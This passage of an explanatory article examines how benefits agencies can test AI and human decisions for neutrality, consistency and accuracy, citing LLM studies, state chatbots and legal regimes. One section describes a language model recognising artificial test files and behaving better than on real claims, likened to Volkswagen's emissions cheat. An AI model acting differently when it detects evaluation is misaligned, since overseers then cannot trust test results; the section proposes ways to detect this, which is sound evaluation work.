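A program that ranked families alphabetically would pass a repeatability test perfectly. An agency that used only that test would have picked Qwen, whose judgments changed least between runs but contradicted each other most often within a run.

All three models were far steadier than those in the first paper. The Llama model appeared in both papers, and its agreement between runs on families rose from 0.13 to 0.88. The second paper uses a different statistic, Kendall's τ, but this usually comes out lower than the earlier measure, so the improvement is real. The researchers had rewritten the prompt to define "more vulnerable" as likelier to need help again within two years, asked for a short reason with each answer, and set the model to vary its wording very little. Much of the original inconsistency therefore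 came from asking a vague question. Even so, about one pair of families in seventeen swapped places between runs, which matters a great deal to a family near the cut-off. The second paper did not test whether the steadier rankings were right.

### Newer models and legal rules

Larger models can apply a stated legal rule very consistently. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 an invented case that 61 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A woman hurt in a car crash would receive $750,000 for her suffering under Nebraska law but only $250,000 under Kansas law. In some versions, the court had to apply the law of the state where the crash happened. In others, a looser standard required the court to pick whichever state was most closely connected to the dispute, which the experiment's designers took to be the one where both parties lived. GPT-5 and Gemini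 3 Pro each gave the expected answer in all 200 runs, while the judges gave it 52% of the time.

Making one side more likeable had no significant effect on the judges or the models. It had affected judges in the experiment underlying *Judge AI* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two authors. In that paper, GPT-4o followed precedent.

Older models did worse. GPT-4.1 was consistent but got half the cases wrong. It always followed the looser standard and never the fixed rule, apparently because it always chose the state where the two people lived.

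Posner and Saran also doubt that the looser standard has only one right answer. The judges may have been using discretion the law gave them, or avoiding a limit on damages they thought unjust. If the standard allows either state's law, GPT-5's perfect score partly measures rigidity.

Tests closer to benefits decisions are less reassuring. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with 35 physicians and psychologists on a question from Polish disability assessments, whether a person needs constant or long-term help from someone else. Reordering the facts or attaching a sadder photograph made no significant difference for the models or the experts, though the samples were small. But in both groups, ratings of how well people functioned were not significantly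 related to decisions to grant support, so two claimants with the same rating could easily get different answers.

The way a model handles exceptions to exceptions can change over time. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 ten times on each of seven cases it had failed under an invented certification law, and it was wrong all 70 times. A month later most of those errors had vanished, although the model's name and version had not changed. The researchers' company sells a competing rule engine, so they have an interest in the result. If they are right, two people with identical claims could get different answers only because one applied in March and the other in April. An agency can avoid this only if its contract fixes the version of the model.

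Even a fixed version of a model varies somewhat in its answers. *Jagged Judges* (2026) reports that leading models used as graders changed their verdict on 2% to 9% of identical reruns. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a model set to vary its answers more freely agreed with itself 86% of the time, while people in an earlier study agreed with each other 81% of the time. If a model gives the less usual answer to a file 5% of the time, two claimants with identical files will get different answers 9.5% of the time (2 × 0.05 × 0.95). Running each file several times and sending split results to a person would catch many of these inconsistencies, but not an error the model makes on every run.

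The very low agreement in the 2025 rankings is therefore a poor guide to current models with clear instructions. The warnings about undefined terms and changes of supplier still hold.

### Same facts, different words

Suppose the second worker, who writes fluent English, is paid and the woman, who doesn't, is refused. Whether that is a failure of neutrality depends on where the difference in outcome arose.

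| What differs | Is a different result a failure? |
|---|---|
| Only the grammar, style or language | Yes. The relevant records are the same. |
| A translation turns "I asked for days" into "I wanted days" | Yes. The agency has damaged her record. |
| He gives the date of his request, and nobody asked her for hers | Yes. The agency left her record thinner. |
| Asked through an interpreter, she says she never requested day shifts | No. The facts differ. |
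| He has a text message from the supervisor, and a proper search finds none for her | Not necessarily. His evidence is stronger, but hers may still be enough. |

The last row is uncomfortable, because both workers may be telling the truth. But the agency can only decide on what it can learn.

Credibility makes the first row harder to apply than it looks. A coherent account with dates and names is better evidence than a vague one, so an adjudicator can't ignore how well a claimant tells their story. She can separate detail from fluency by asking for specifics. Language models need to separate the two as well, since some favoured loan applicants who seemed proficient in English. Their answers can also change with the wording of a question. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) systematically reworded questions about 138 insurance scenarios, and it urges caution about using models to interpret legal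 language.

An agency could have one model turn each statement into a plain list of facts, and show only that list to whoever decides the claim. This removes the style, but the model might overlook a fact in clumsy English that it would have caught in fluent English. The claimant should therefore hear the list read back in her own language and be able to correct it.

### One model or many caseworkers

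Giving every claim to one model would end the lottery of caseworkers. The objection is that everyone would then share the model's errors.

Suppose 10,000 claimants have an unusual care arrangement, and each adjudicator has a 10% chance of misreading it. About 1,000 people are wrongly refused. If the agency instead uses one model with the same 10% chance of misreading the arrangement, the expected number is still 1,000, but the actual number is either zero or 10,000. A second opinion also helps less. A claimant has a 0.1% chance of being wrongly refused by all three of three independent adjudicators, but a 10% chance of being wrongly refused every time if the same model decides all three times.

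Defenders of the single model can reply that the lottery was never a safeguard. The 1,000 people were refused for no good reason, and because their cases were scattered, nobody may notice the pattern. An error that affects 10,000 people in the same way is easier to spot, and one correction fixes it for all of them.

This is persuasive where the law is clear. Where the law is vague, disagreement between officials is useful because it alerts an appeal body to a question it needs to settle, and using a model can hide that question. In the Polish study, psychologists granted support in an average of 5.35 out of ten cases and physicians in 3.67, mainly, it seems, because psychologists counted communication and social contact among a person's "basic life needs". The models' decisions mostly matched the physicians' narrower interpretation, and they granted support about as rarely. If the assessment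 boards adopted such a model, that interpretation would become the rule for everyone, even though no minister or court had chosen it.

Using several models may not bring the disagreement back. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three examiners and 26 models mark the same Thai bar exam answers. Where the marking rules were silent, the examiners split between two defensible readings, but 22 of the models gave marks that matched or came close to the majority's. Agreement between models also doesn't show that they are right. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of human rights cases, model graders agreed with one another more than with the human annotators.

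A single model is the better choice for clear rules if a refused claimant can reach a decider who doesn't rely on it. For vague terms, the agency should first have several people independently decide the same sample of claims, because their disagreements show where it needs to publish an interpretation. A single model is also supposed to let one correction fix every case, which did not happen under Robodebt. When an agency finds that its model misread one claim, it has to find and reopen every other claim with the same feature, whether or not anyone appealed.

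## How neutrality could be tested

An agency can reopen the claims its model misread only if it learns of the errors. Some claimants never appeal, so the agency has to look for errors itself. Each of the six requirements of a neutral decision suggests a test. The tests should cover officials as well as software, because a claimant's result depends on both.

### Cases with known answers

To test whether decisions follow the law and the evidence, lawyers who had no part in building the system can write claims to which the law gives a clear answer. Two lawyers should answer each claim separately. If they disagree, the right answer is unclear and the claim should be removed from the test. The agency then compares the system's answers to the remaining claims with the lawyers' answers.

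The most useful test cases are close to a legal boundary. When Ho and colleagues asked Mississippi's unemployment chatbot how much a claimant must have earned, it answered $780 over the base period, the twelve months of past earnings that the state examines. The rule requires $780 in the highest-earning quarter of that period. A test claimant who earned $5,000 in one quarter would pass either version, so she wouldn't expose the mistake. Someone who earned $195 in each of four quarters would, because her $780 total meets the chatbot's rule but not the real one. Robodebt would have passed a test made up only of steady earners, but one test case of a man who worked for half the year would have exposed the error of averaging income.

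A tester can read a rule engine's code, find each point where the program's behavior changes and write a case for either side. A language model has no such list of branches, and nobody can try every case, since a claim with just thirty yes-or-no facts can take more than a billion forms. Invented cases also tend to be tidy, so they test whether a system can apply the law to facts that somebody has already sorted out. The warehouse worker's file, by contrast, contains two conflicting stories and a doctor's letter. An agency should therefore also test the system on real closed files and have lawyers decide them afresh.

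### Changing a fact that should not matter

To check the second requirement, the tester runs a counterfactual test on real files by changing a surname, a nationality, the language of a statement or a proxy such as a postcode, and seeing whether the decision changes.

A neutrality test needs to compare the results for each file as well as overall approval rates. Suppose a tester changes the surname in 1,000 files, and 30 approvals become refusals while 30 refusals become approvals. The approval rate stays the same even though 60 results changed. Some of those changes may be random variation, so the tester also needs to run each unaltered file twice and count how many results differ.

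Running the same file both ways makes small effects much easier to find. If a change of name lowers the approval rate from 60% to 57%, with 5% of files switching to refusal and 2% to approval, running about 610 files in both versions would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing two separate groups of claimants would take about 4,230 files in each group for the same chance.

The test's value depends on what the tester changes. If only the surname is changed, the postcode and phrasing may still indicate the claimant's origin. Changing all three together addresses this, but then the tester can't tell which one mattered, and a heavy rewrite may accidentally change a relevant fact. Both versions are worth running. Neither can help a claimant whose file is thin because an interviewer asked her too few questions, since both start from the file as written.

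### Comparing errors before and after the money changes

A tester can rarely detect the effect of a financial stake in a single decision. Any effect would appear in the balance between wrongful denials and wrongful payments, so the tester has to measure both and check whether the balance shifts when the agency's incentives change.

If wrongful denials rose from 12% to 16% of refusals in states that had to start paying part of the cost of benefits, and from 12% to 13% in other states, the extra three points would be an estimate of the effect of cost-sharing. This assumes that the two groups of states would otherwise have changed alike. For American food assistance, the comparison would have to start before Congress passed the cost-sharing law, because states began reacting to it long before their first payment was due. It would also have to count people who gave up on their applications, since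 an agency under pressure can lose applicants without refusing anyone.

The agency can test software more cleanly by running 1,000 old files through both the version it used before the incentive changed and the version it uses now. The claimants are the same, so any consistent difference comes from the software. But this test wouldn't detect whether caseworkers have started asking for more documents.

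### Adding a correction

The fourth requirement is that what the claimant says can change the decision. The tester takes files that the system has refused and adds a reply containing evidence that should reverse the result. For the warehouse worker, this might be a text message in which her supervisor turns down her request for day shifts. The tester should submit the reply through the channel claimants use, such as an online form, a letter or a phone call. A model may respond correctly to evidence pasted into its prompt, but claimants can't benefit from this if the form gives them nowhere to enter that evidence.

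The same files also need replies that should change nothing, such as an angry insistence that the claimant knows the law. Otherwise a system that gives in to everyone would pass. Ho and colleagues ran a similar test on five state chatbots. They wrote that they knew "for a fact" that someone who quits a job out of dissatisfaction is entitled to benefits, and asked the chatbots to confirm it. Four responded with the actual rules, while Florida's only thanked them and asked what else it could help with.

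Testers write clear, complete corrections because they know what is wrong with the file. Real claimants may not know, especially if the notice was vague, so a good score on this test doesn't prove that they get a fair hearing.

### Removing the stated reason

A tester can check whether a decision rests on the reasons given in the decision letter by deleting the evidence for those reasons and running the claim again. Suppose a worker's claim was refused because her supervisor denies that she ever asked for day shifts. Without the supervisor's statement, her own account is uncontradicted, so the claim should no longer be refused. If it still is, the letter either left out another ground or gave a false one. When a letter cites several grounds, each sufficient by itself, the tester has to remove them all at once.

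A letter can pass this test and still mislead. A model might refuse a claim only when a supervisor contradicts the claimant and the claimant's English is clumsy, while the letter cites only the supervisor's statement. Deleting that statement would reverse the refusal, so the stated reason would look genuine. But a fluent claimant facing the same statement would have been paid. Detecting this requires a counterfactual test that changes the claimant's English and keeps the facts the same.

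### Repeating and rewording

Testing the last requirement, that like cases get like decisions, means running the same file many times and then running reworded versions of it. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026) describes using the first method on software that advises students, by submitting each student's record ten times and counting how often the recommendation differed from the first one.

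Running a model ten times on the same file can fail to show that its answers vary. If the model gives its less common answer 5% of the time, there is about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that all ten runs give the usual one. It takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the less common answer at least once. An agency can use fewer runs per file if it tests many files and wants only the average rate of disagreement.

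A person needs to check each rewording, because a paraphrase that turns "I asked" into "I wanted" changes the evidence. Neither version of the test catches a mistake that the system makes every time.

### Why refusals and unflagged claims need random samples

All six tests use files that somebody selected or altered. To learn how often an agency makes mistakes in its ordinary work, reviewers have to reinvestigate a random sample of its decisions, including those that nobody complained about.

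Appeals are a poor measure of how many refusals were wrong. If an agency refuses 10,000 people, 500 appeal and 250 win, then at least 2.5% of the refusals were wrong. The other 9,500 could all have been right or all wrong, so the true share could be anywhere from 2.5% to 97.5%. Reviewing payments doesn't narrow this range, because it leaves out the people who were refused.

The same problem affects claims that a risk model does not flag. Suppose a model flags 1,000 of 10,000 claims, and officials find errors in 300 of those flagged. If 1% of the other 9,000 claims contain errors, the model caught 300 of 390 claims with errors, or 77%. If 10% do, it caught 300 of 1,200, or 25%. The agency's records would be the same in both cases. Checking 300 unflagged claims at random would usually show which case is true, since officials would find errors in about three claims in the first case and thirty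 in the second.

U.S. states have reviewed random samples of unemployment insurance refusals since 2001. The samples are drawn weekly and audited by investigators who are independent of the original decision, according to guidance from the U.S. Department of Labor. *Workers Denied*, a brief from the National Employment Law Project (NELP), reports that between 9% and 19% of all refusals over ten years were improper. Rates vary widely between states. In 2020, 17.68% of refusals over past earnings were improper nationally, compared with 45.01% in New Mexico, according to NELP's *Proposed Performance Standards for Equitable Access to Unemployment Insurance* (2023). For refusals over how a job ended, the kind the warehouse worker faces, the national rate was 10.25%.

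These reviews can miss wrongful refusals. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description* shows that reviewers never interviewed the claimant in about half of the completed reviews of refusals over job separation, compared with 19% of reviews of payments. A reviewer who doesn't speak to the worker may never hear about the text message and so confirm a wrongful refusal. The sample also leaves out people who withdrew their claims.

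### How many cases are enough

For a random sample, the number of cases needed to estimate a rate *p* to within a margin *m*, at 95% confidence, is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*².

If about 10% of refusals are wrong, an agency that wants to estimate that rate to within 2 percentage points at 95% confidence needs a sample of about 865 refusals (3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0004). The confidence level means that if the agency drew many such samples, about 95% of the resulting ranges would include the true rate. The required sample size hardly depends on whether the agency refuses 50,000 people a year or five million. Halving the margin to 1 point takes four times as many cases, about 3,460.

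Comparing two groups takes more. To detect a difference between rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ with 80% power, meaning that the study would find a real difference of that size four times in five, the agency needs in each group

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

For rates of 10% and 14%, this comes to about 1,030 refusals per group. For 10% and 12%, it is about 3,830.

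By these standards, the federal samples are small. Each year, each state reviews 150 refusals based on past earnings, 150 based on how a job ended and 150 based on other conditions, such as being available for work. At a rate of 10%, a sample of 150 has a margin of error of almost 5 points. An example report from the U.S. Department of Labor gives a margin of 5.95 points around a rate of 11.55%, based on 128 cases. A state would need nearly six years to review 865 refusals of one type. If a fifth of the people sampled belonged to a minority group, it would need about 34 years to review 1,030 from that group. Combining the states' samples gives a precise national figure but can't show which state has the problem. An agency that wants to compare groups should therefore review extra refusals from the smaller ones.

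A larger sample doesn't correct for careless reviewers. If they miss a fifth of the wrongful denials, a true rate of 10% will look like 8% however many files they read.

It is fairer to compare groups by the share of entitled people who are refused than by the share of refusals that are wrong. If an agency refuses 2,000 people, 10% of them wrongly, and approves 8,000, 5% of them wrongly, it has refused 200 entitled people and approved 7,600, so 2.6% of entitled people were refused. Estimating this share requires random samples of approvals as well as refusals.

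### The state chatbots and the tax help line

Simple tests can reveal failures in benefits chatbots. Ho and colleagues asked the chatbots they found on 25 states' websites three questions about unemployment insurance. Only 14 gave a helpful answer about how to file a claim, and eight could say which documents to bring. Six gave a relevant answer about whether someone who quits over health problems can qualify. Georgia had announced that its chatbot identified requests accurately 99% of the time, but it failed the question about documents. New York's chatbot had won an innovation award but couldn't answer any of the three questions.

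Five of the chatbots appeared to use generative AI, and they did better. The researchers gave these five a longer test of eleven questions and published ten of the questions.

| State | Correct | Wrong, contradictory or unverifiable | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Indiana** | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| **Mississippi** | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| **Florida** | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| **Michigan** | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| **South Dakota** | 3 | 3 | 5 |

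The chatbots answered questions about quitting and labor disputes well but made mistakes with sums and dates. Florida's gave the correct earnings formula and calculated that the claimant needed $4,500, but then answered that $7,000 was too little. South Dakota's gave a base period that extended months past the end of the spell of unemployment. Eleven questions are too few to establish an error rate, and the chatbots only give advice. But a claimant who believes that $7,000 is too little may never apply, so a sample of refusals would not include her.

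The telephone help line of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, is an example of a service that has been evaluated repeatedly. It opened in 1974 and soon took nearly 20 million calls a year. In 1978 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that staff answered 96% of calls and gave correct answers 87% of the time, or 79% when they passed a question to a specialist. In 1987 the GAO reported that 38% of answers were wrong or incomplete. Service may have declined, but the two results aren't strictly comparable because the first audit was small and the GAO improved its questions before the second.

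The IRS objected to the GAO's methods and in 1988 built its own system of test calls, which the GAO checked and found reliable. By 2008 the error rate had fallen to 9%, but the improvement came with longer waits, and the IRS was planning for nearly three in ten calls not to get through. The IRS now reviews a random sample of recorded calls and reports that about 90% of its answers on tax law are correct.

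The IRS also learned how easily a test of new software can mislead. In 1989 it tried a program that told staff which questions to ask callers, and accuracy appeared to rise by 21%. The GAO pointed out that the IRS hadn't checked whether staff used the program properly, or at all. The White House budget office refused to pay for more until the IRS tested it further.

State unemployment offices have nothing comparable. When researchers made 2,000 calls to government offices in 2021, fewer than 40% of those to unemployment agencies reached a live person.

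### Evaluation as due process

Ho and colleagues argue that an agency owes this kind of testing to claimants as a matter of constitutional law. In their words, "evaluation is due process". Their main argument has four premises:

1. People have a property interest in the benefits they receive, so the state may not stop them without a fair procedure.
2. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, whether a procedure is fair enough depends partly on the risk that it will wrongly take a benefit away, and on how far another safeguard would lower that risk.
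3. An agency that hasn't measured its AI's errors doesn't know either of these things.
4. Without them it can't weigh the factors that *Mathews* requires, and it exposes claimants to a risk whose size nobody knows.

They conclude that adopting AI that significantly affects benefits, without evaluating it first, probably violates due process.

The first two premises are settled law for people who already receive a benefit, and the third is hard to dispute. The step from the fourth premise to the conclusion is weak, because a procedure can be accurate even if nobody has measured it, and a court asks whether the procedure was good enough, not whether the agency measured its accuracy. In *Mathews* itself, the Supreme Court approved a procedure without knowing its error rate, giving more weight to the written medical evidence than to the disputed appeal figures. The argument works better as a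 rule that puts the burden of proof on the agency. The agency chose the system and holds the files, so if it can't show how often the system is wrong, a court can reasonably assume that the error rate is too high.

Courts have done some of this testing. A Michigan state court held that the unemployment agency's use of untested automated decisions violated the state constitution. The parallel federal case shrank to four plaintiffs, and an appeals court gave the officials immunity because no earlier ruling had clearly established that notices like theirs were inadequate. Much of that case was about the wording of letters, with little attention to how the agency had designed or supervised the software. In Missouri, by contrast, the judge in effect ordered an evaluation by requiring the food assistance agency to report its call waiting times and the share of denials due to missed interviews.

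The article makes two more arguments. Under the legal standard for arbitrary decisions, an agency that ignores error rates has ignored an important part of the problem, though courts hesitate to tell agencies which studies to run. Federal purchasing rules also call for testing before the government accepts a product. These rules don't directly bind the states, but many states model their own on them. Ho and colleagues concede that none of this creates an explicit, binding duty.

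They also acknowledge that testing only AI would give agencies a reason to keep bad manual systems that nobody tests. They propose fitting the testing to the risk, letting small pilots go ahead with safeguards, and measuring human staff by the same standard. Measuring staff matters most, because an agency can't judge whether an AI with an 8% error rate would be an improvement without knowing whether the staff it would replace get 5% or 25% of cases wrong.

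Ho and colleagues go too far in one proposal. They would treat the federal condition for automating unemployment decisions, that the facts "lead to only one conclusion", as met wherever testing shows that decisions made with AI are more accurate than those made without it. But that condition is about the facts of a claim. A system can be more accurate than human adjudicators on average while the facts of the warehouse worker's case still support two conclusions, and she is still entitled to have somebody listen to her side.

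### Fixing a version and replaying decisions

Test results apply only to the system tested, so the agency also has to show that it used that system, unchanged, on every claim. Computer scientists call this procedural regularity. It means that the same rules produced each decision, the agency set those rules before it knew whom they would affect, and anyone with the rules and the claim file can reproduce the result.

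An agency can prove that it fixed the rules in advance without publishing them. It combines the exact version of its software, *v*, with a secret random key, *k*, and uses a standard mathematical function *H* to compute a short fingerprint of the two:

*c* = *H*(*v*, *k*).

The agency publishes *c*, a fingerprint of its software from which nobody can work out the software itself. If a court later demands to see the software, the agency hands over the software *v* and the key *k*, and an expert recomputes the fingerprint and compares it with *c*. A different version would produce a different fingerprint. The method can't stop an agency from refusing to hand anything over, and it doesn't prove that the agency used the version it fingerprinted for a particular claim.

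To test neutrality, the agency needs a log. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends recording the model's exact version, the software and hardware it ran on, the settings and the precise request. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a hazard-analysis tool that records a fingerprint of every prompt and response but, by default, not their text. This protects privacy and exposes tampering. But a fingerprint can't recreate a lost file, so a benefits agency should securely keep the file itself for as long as the claimant can appeal.

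With a rule engine, replaying the log should give exactly the same answer. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) notes that repeated requests to a language model can get different results even under settings meant to prevent it. According to *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026), Google's documentation says that Gemini models from version 3.6 Flash onward ignore one of those settings, "temperature", which used to control how much answers vary.

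Replay is still useful if the agency treats it as a statistical test. Suppose the log shows that the model recommended denying the warehouse worker's claim, but in 49 of 50 replays the model recommends paying her. Either the original recommendation was a fluke or the log is incomplete, and in both cases she should get a new decision.

Random samples need similar protection, because an agency that draws its own sample of refusals could redraw it until the results looked good. To prevent this, the agency and an outside auditor can each commit to a secret number, then reveal both and use them together to start the random draw, so that neither can control which cases are drawn.

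Procedural regularity doesn't make a system fair. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, Kim (2017) replies to computer scientists and lawyers who had proposed tools of this kind. She argues that the tools can't rule out discrimination, because the causes of bias often lie in society and not in the code. Procedural regularity doesn't make a system accurate either. In Robodebt, the government could have committed to its averaging formula in advance, logged every use of it and reproduced every calculation perfectly, and the debts would still have been false.

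### Disputed answers and changing models

Most of these tests assume that somebody knows the right answer. Where the law is vague, reviewers may disagree with each other as often as they disagree with the system. If two experienced adjudicators agree on 90% of a set of files, a model that agrees with one of them on 90% of the files matches that adjudicator as often as the other does. Scoring the model against a single reviewer would treat that reviewer's opinions as law. When reviewers disagree on a case, it is better to record it as disputed and check only that the system gives an answer the law permits.

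The federal reviews of unemployment claims show that whose judgment settles a dispute can affect the published rate. If reviewers find that the agency overpaid someone, and still disagree after an appeals body reverses that finding, the overpayment rate excludes the case. But if reviewers find that the agency wrongly refused someone, the case stays in the rate of improper denials even after an official reversal that they dispute, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's definitions. Both conventions are defensible, but the difference matters when comparing the two rates.

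Even an agreed set of questions may not be representative. During its argument with the IRS, the GAO admitted that "no one knows what constitutes a representative set" of test questions. Random samples of real claims avoid this problem because nobody has to choose the questions.

Results also go out of date because a provider can change a hosted model without changing its name (*Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, 2026). Updates can also improve results. Indiana's chatbot gave several answers that contradicted the state's handbook in August 2024, but only one wrong answer in the longer test the following year. Either way, an agency can't rely on last year's score and should rerun its tests before accepting an update. Its contract should let it return to the old version if the new one does worse. The contract should also keep the old version available until the time for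 appeals has passed, because nobody can replay that version's decisions once the provider retires it.

### Systems that recognize a test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because their software detected the test and cut pollution while it lasted. Eligibility software could also behave differently when tested, even if nobody intends it to. A vendor that knows the test cases may adjust its product until it passes them, without improving how it handles claims the tests leave out. A language model may detect signs that a file is artificial, such as a perfectly complete set of documents or a claimant called Jane Doe, and handle it more carefully than a real one, as officials do when they know a reviewer is watching.

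Whether a file is a test has no bearing on whether the claimant is entitled to benefits, so it belongs with the irrelevant facts, *x*, in the second requirement. A tester can check whether it affects decisions in the same way. The agency runs copies of closed files through the system twice, once labeled as an evaluation and once looking like ordinary work, and compares the decisions. This catches a system that responds to the label but not one that responds to some clue the tester hasn't noticed.

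Test cases hidden in live work are harder to recognize. An auditor invents claimants whose entitlement is clear, enters their claims through the normal channels, and cancels any payment before it goes out. Early auditors of the IRS help line showed that this is practical by phoning in with questions whose answers they already knew. Benefit claims take more preparation. An invented worker needs matching wage records and an employer who will answer the agency's letters, and every test claim takes staff time away from real claimants. A few hundred test claims a year, spread across offices and combined with random reviews of real decisions, would be a reasonable compromise. The auditor must also keep the list of invented claimants from everyone who runs the system, which is difficult if the auditor works for them.

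## Who checks, and under what legal duty

An auditor from outside the agency could keep that list secret, but she would need a legal right to submit the invented claims and see what happened to them. The rules in the European Union, Canada, the United States, Britain and Australia mostly require an agency to assess its own software and publish some information about it. Outsiders have to request information, sue or investigate to learn the rest.

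The evidence investigators need depends on the fault. Anyone who read Robodebt's rules could have found the step that spread a year's income over 26 fortnights. The code of a risk model or language model reveals much less, because the model's behavior depends on what it learned in training. Investigators therefore need the trained model itself. To learn how often the agency wrongly refuses real people, they need the files of decided claims.

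### Five sets of rules

| | Main duty | Outside checker | What the public sees | Sanction | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU** | Assess the effect on people's rights before first use | National regulators | Entry in an EU database | Fines for companies; each country decides whether to fine public bodies | Applies to benefits from December 2027 |
| **Canada** | Assess impact, test for bias, get expert review | None with power to enforce it directly | Impact assessment and summary of the review | Internal discipline | In force for federal departments |
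| **United States** | Test, assess and monitor high-impact AI | White House budget office | Yearly list of AI uses | Agency must stop using AI that fails | Deadline passed in April 2026; states not bound |
| **Britain** | Publish a record of each tool; consider equality | Courts and the equality regulator | Transparency records | A court can find the use unlawful | In force, but the records are only government policy |
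| **Australia** | Help the Ombudsman; disclose automation in privacy policies | Ombudsman and Information Commissioner | Privacy policies | Small fine for obstructing the Ombudsman | No general framework |

None of these rules expressly requires an agency to publish how often it wrongly refuses people.

The EU's AI Act is the most demanding on paper. Before first using a high-risk system to decide on benefits, an agency must write a fundamental rights impact assessment. The assessment describes how and how often the agency will use the system, whom it is likely to affect, how it could harm them, how people will oversee it and how claimants can complain. The agency reports the results to a national market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act. That authority can demand documents and training data, and source code only if documents and tests are not enough to establish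 whether the system complies. The Act lets the developer certify a benefits system, so no outside body has to approve it before launch.

Benefits agencies do not yet have to do any of this. The postponement that the Commission proposed in 2025 became law this summer, after member states gave final approval in June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The rules for benefits now start on December 2, 2027, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. Developers who follow such standards can presume that they comply with the Act. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard for high-risk systems by October 2026. Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that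 the Act asks too much of high-risk systems and criticizes lawmakers for postponing the rules without fixing this.

Missing standards are a fair reason to postpone technical requirements, but an agency doesn't need a standard to write down whom its software could harm. Claimants may also wait well past 2027, because the Act as adopted in 2024 gave systems already in use by public authorities until August 2030 to comply.

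Under Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department must complete a questionnaire that assigns its system one of four impact levels, then publish the result before launch. Qualified experts must review any system above the lowest level, and a person must make the final decision at the two highest. Departments must also secure the right to inspect and test a vendor's software for audits and court cases. The directive's weakness is enforcement, because the Treasury Board, which supervises compliance, belongs to the same government as the departments. The directive doesn't apply to the provinces, which run social assistance, so the benefits it covers are mainly federal ones such as Employment Insurance.

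In April 2025, the White House budget office issued rules for "high-impact" AI, separate from its later instructions on ideological neutrality. The rules cover AI that serves as a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people, including access to benefits. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and offer people a way to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements. Like the order on ideology, the rules don't bind the state that handles the warehouse worker's claim. But the federal government pays states to run their unemployment programmes and could attach similar conditions to that money.

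Since 2024, the British government has required its departments to publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public, but by January 2025 it had published only 33 records. The equality duty in the Equality Act 2010 has more force. It requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using facial recognition without checking whether it was biased by race or sex. The duty covers how carefully an agency considers discrimination, not what it then decides, so an agency that measures a disparity, thinks hard about it and keeps its model may still have complied.

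### What Australia has enacted since Robodebt

The Royal Commission made two recommendations on automation. The first was a consistent legal framework, with a clear path to review, plain-language explanations on departmental websites, and algorithms open to independent experts. The second was a body with power to audit automated decisions for technical faults, unfairness and bias. The Commission asked the government only to "consider" these reforms. The government accepted both recommendations in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) and promised to consider the reforms, but three years later it has enacted neither.

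The legal scholar Fraser notes that the Commission recommended a framework for automated decision-making in July 2023. The government held a consultation on it that ended in January 2025 and spoke with 46 interested people and organisations, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024). In July 2026, ministers again promised to develop a framework (Rowland, Wells and colleagues, in *AI Consumer safety priorities*). Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes a private bill, introduced on September 7, that would require agencies to disclose automation and let humans override high-risk decisions. By late November, OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) listed no later stage. The government has separately proposed an AI safety regulator, after an AI agent accessed a Medicare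 data portal (iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*).

Australia's Parliament passed a narrower law, the *Oversight Legislation Amendment (Robodebt Royal Commission Response and Other Measures) Act 2025*, which lets the Ombudsman's investigators search an agency's electronic records remotely after giving written notice. Officials must use their "best endeavours" to help. An agency head who fails to provide reasonable assistance with a remote search can be fined 10 penalty units (A$3,300 when the Act began). Staff who don't cooperate may also breach their code of conduct, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Enhanced oversight of the APS* (2025).

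These powers respond to the Ombudsman's 2017 Robodebt investigation. InnovationAus' *Ombudsman armed with new powers to avoid Robodebt repeat* recounts how officials stalled that investigation by withholding key documents. Remote access might have uncovered those documents sooner, but searching records doesn't reveal that an official is lying about them. The Ombudsman also still can't order an agency to stop.

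Two other changes make automation easier to discover. The tribunal that replaced the old appeals body in 2024 must publish decisions that reach a significant conclusion of law, so someone fighting a future Robodebt could learn that another person had won. According to the Attorney-General's Department, privacy policies must also cover automated decisions from December 10, 2026. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* says these can include decisions that use ordinary software and those where a person makes the final decision. In January, the Information Commissioner reported that only four of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions said on their websites that they did so, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

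Meanwhile, Parliament has allowed more automation. A new law lets computers make some decisions in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for disabled people's support. The NDIS Commission's *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026* (2026) dates the law to August 19. iTnews reported that the bill extended to "evaluative determinations", which require discretion or judgment. Santow and Sacher (2026), one of them a former Human Rights Commissioner, called it baffling to permit this with so few safeguards.

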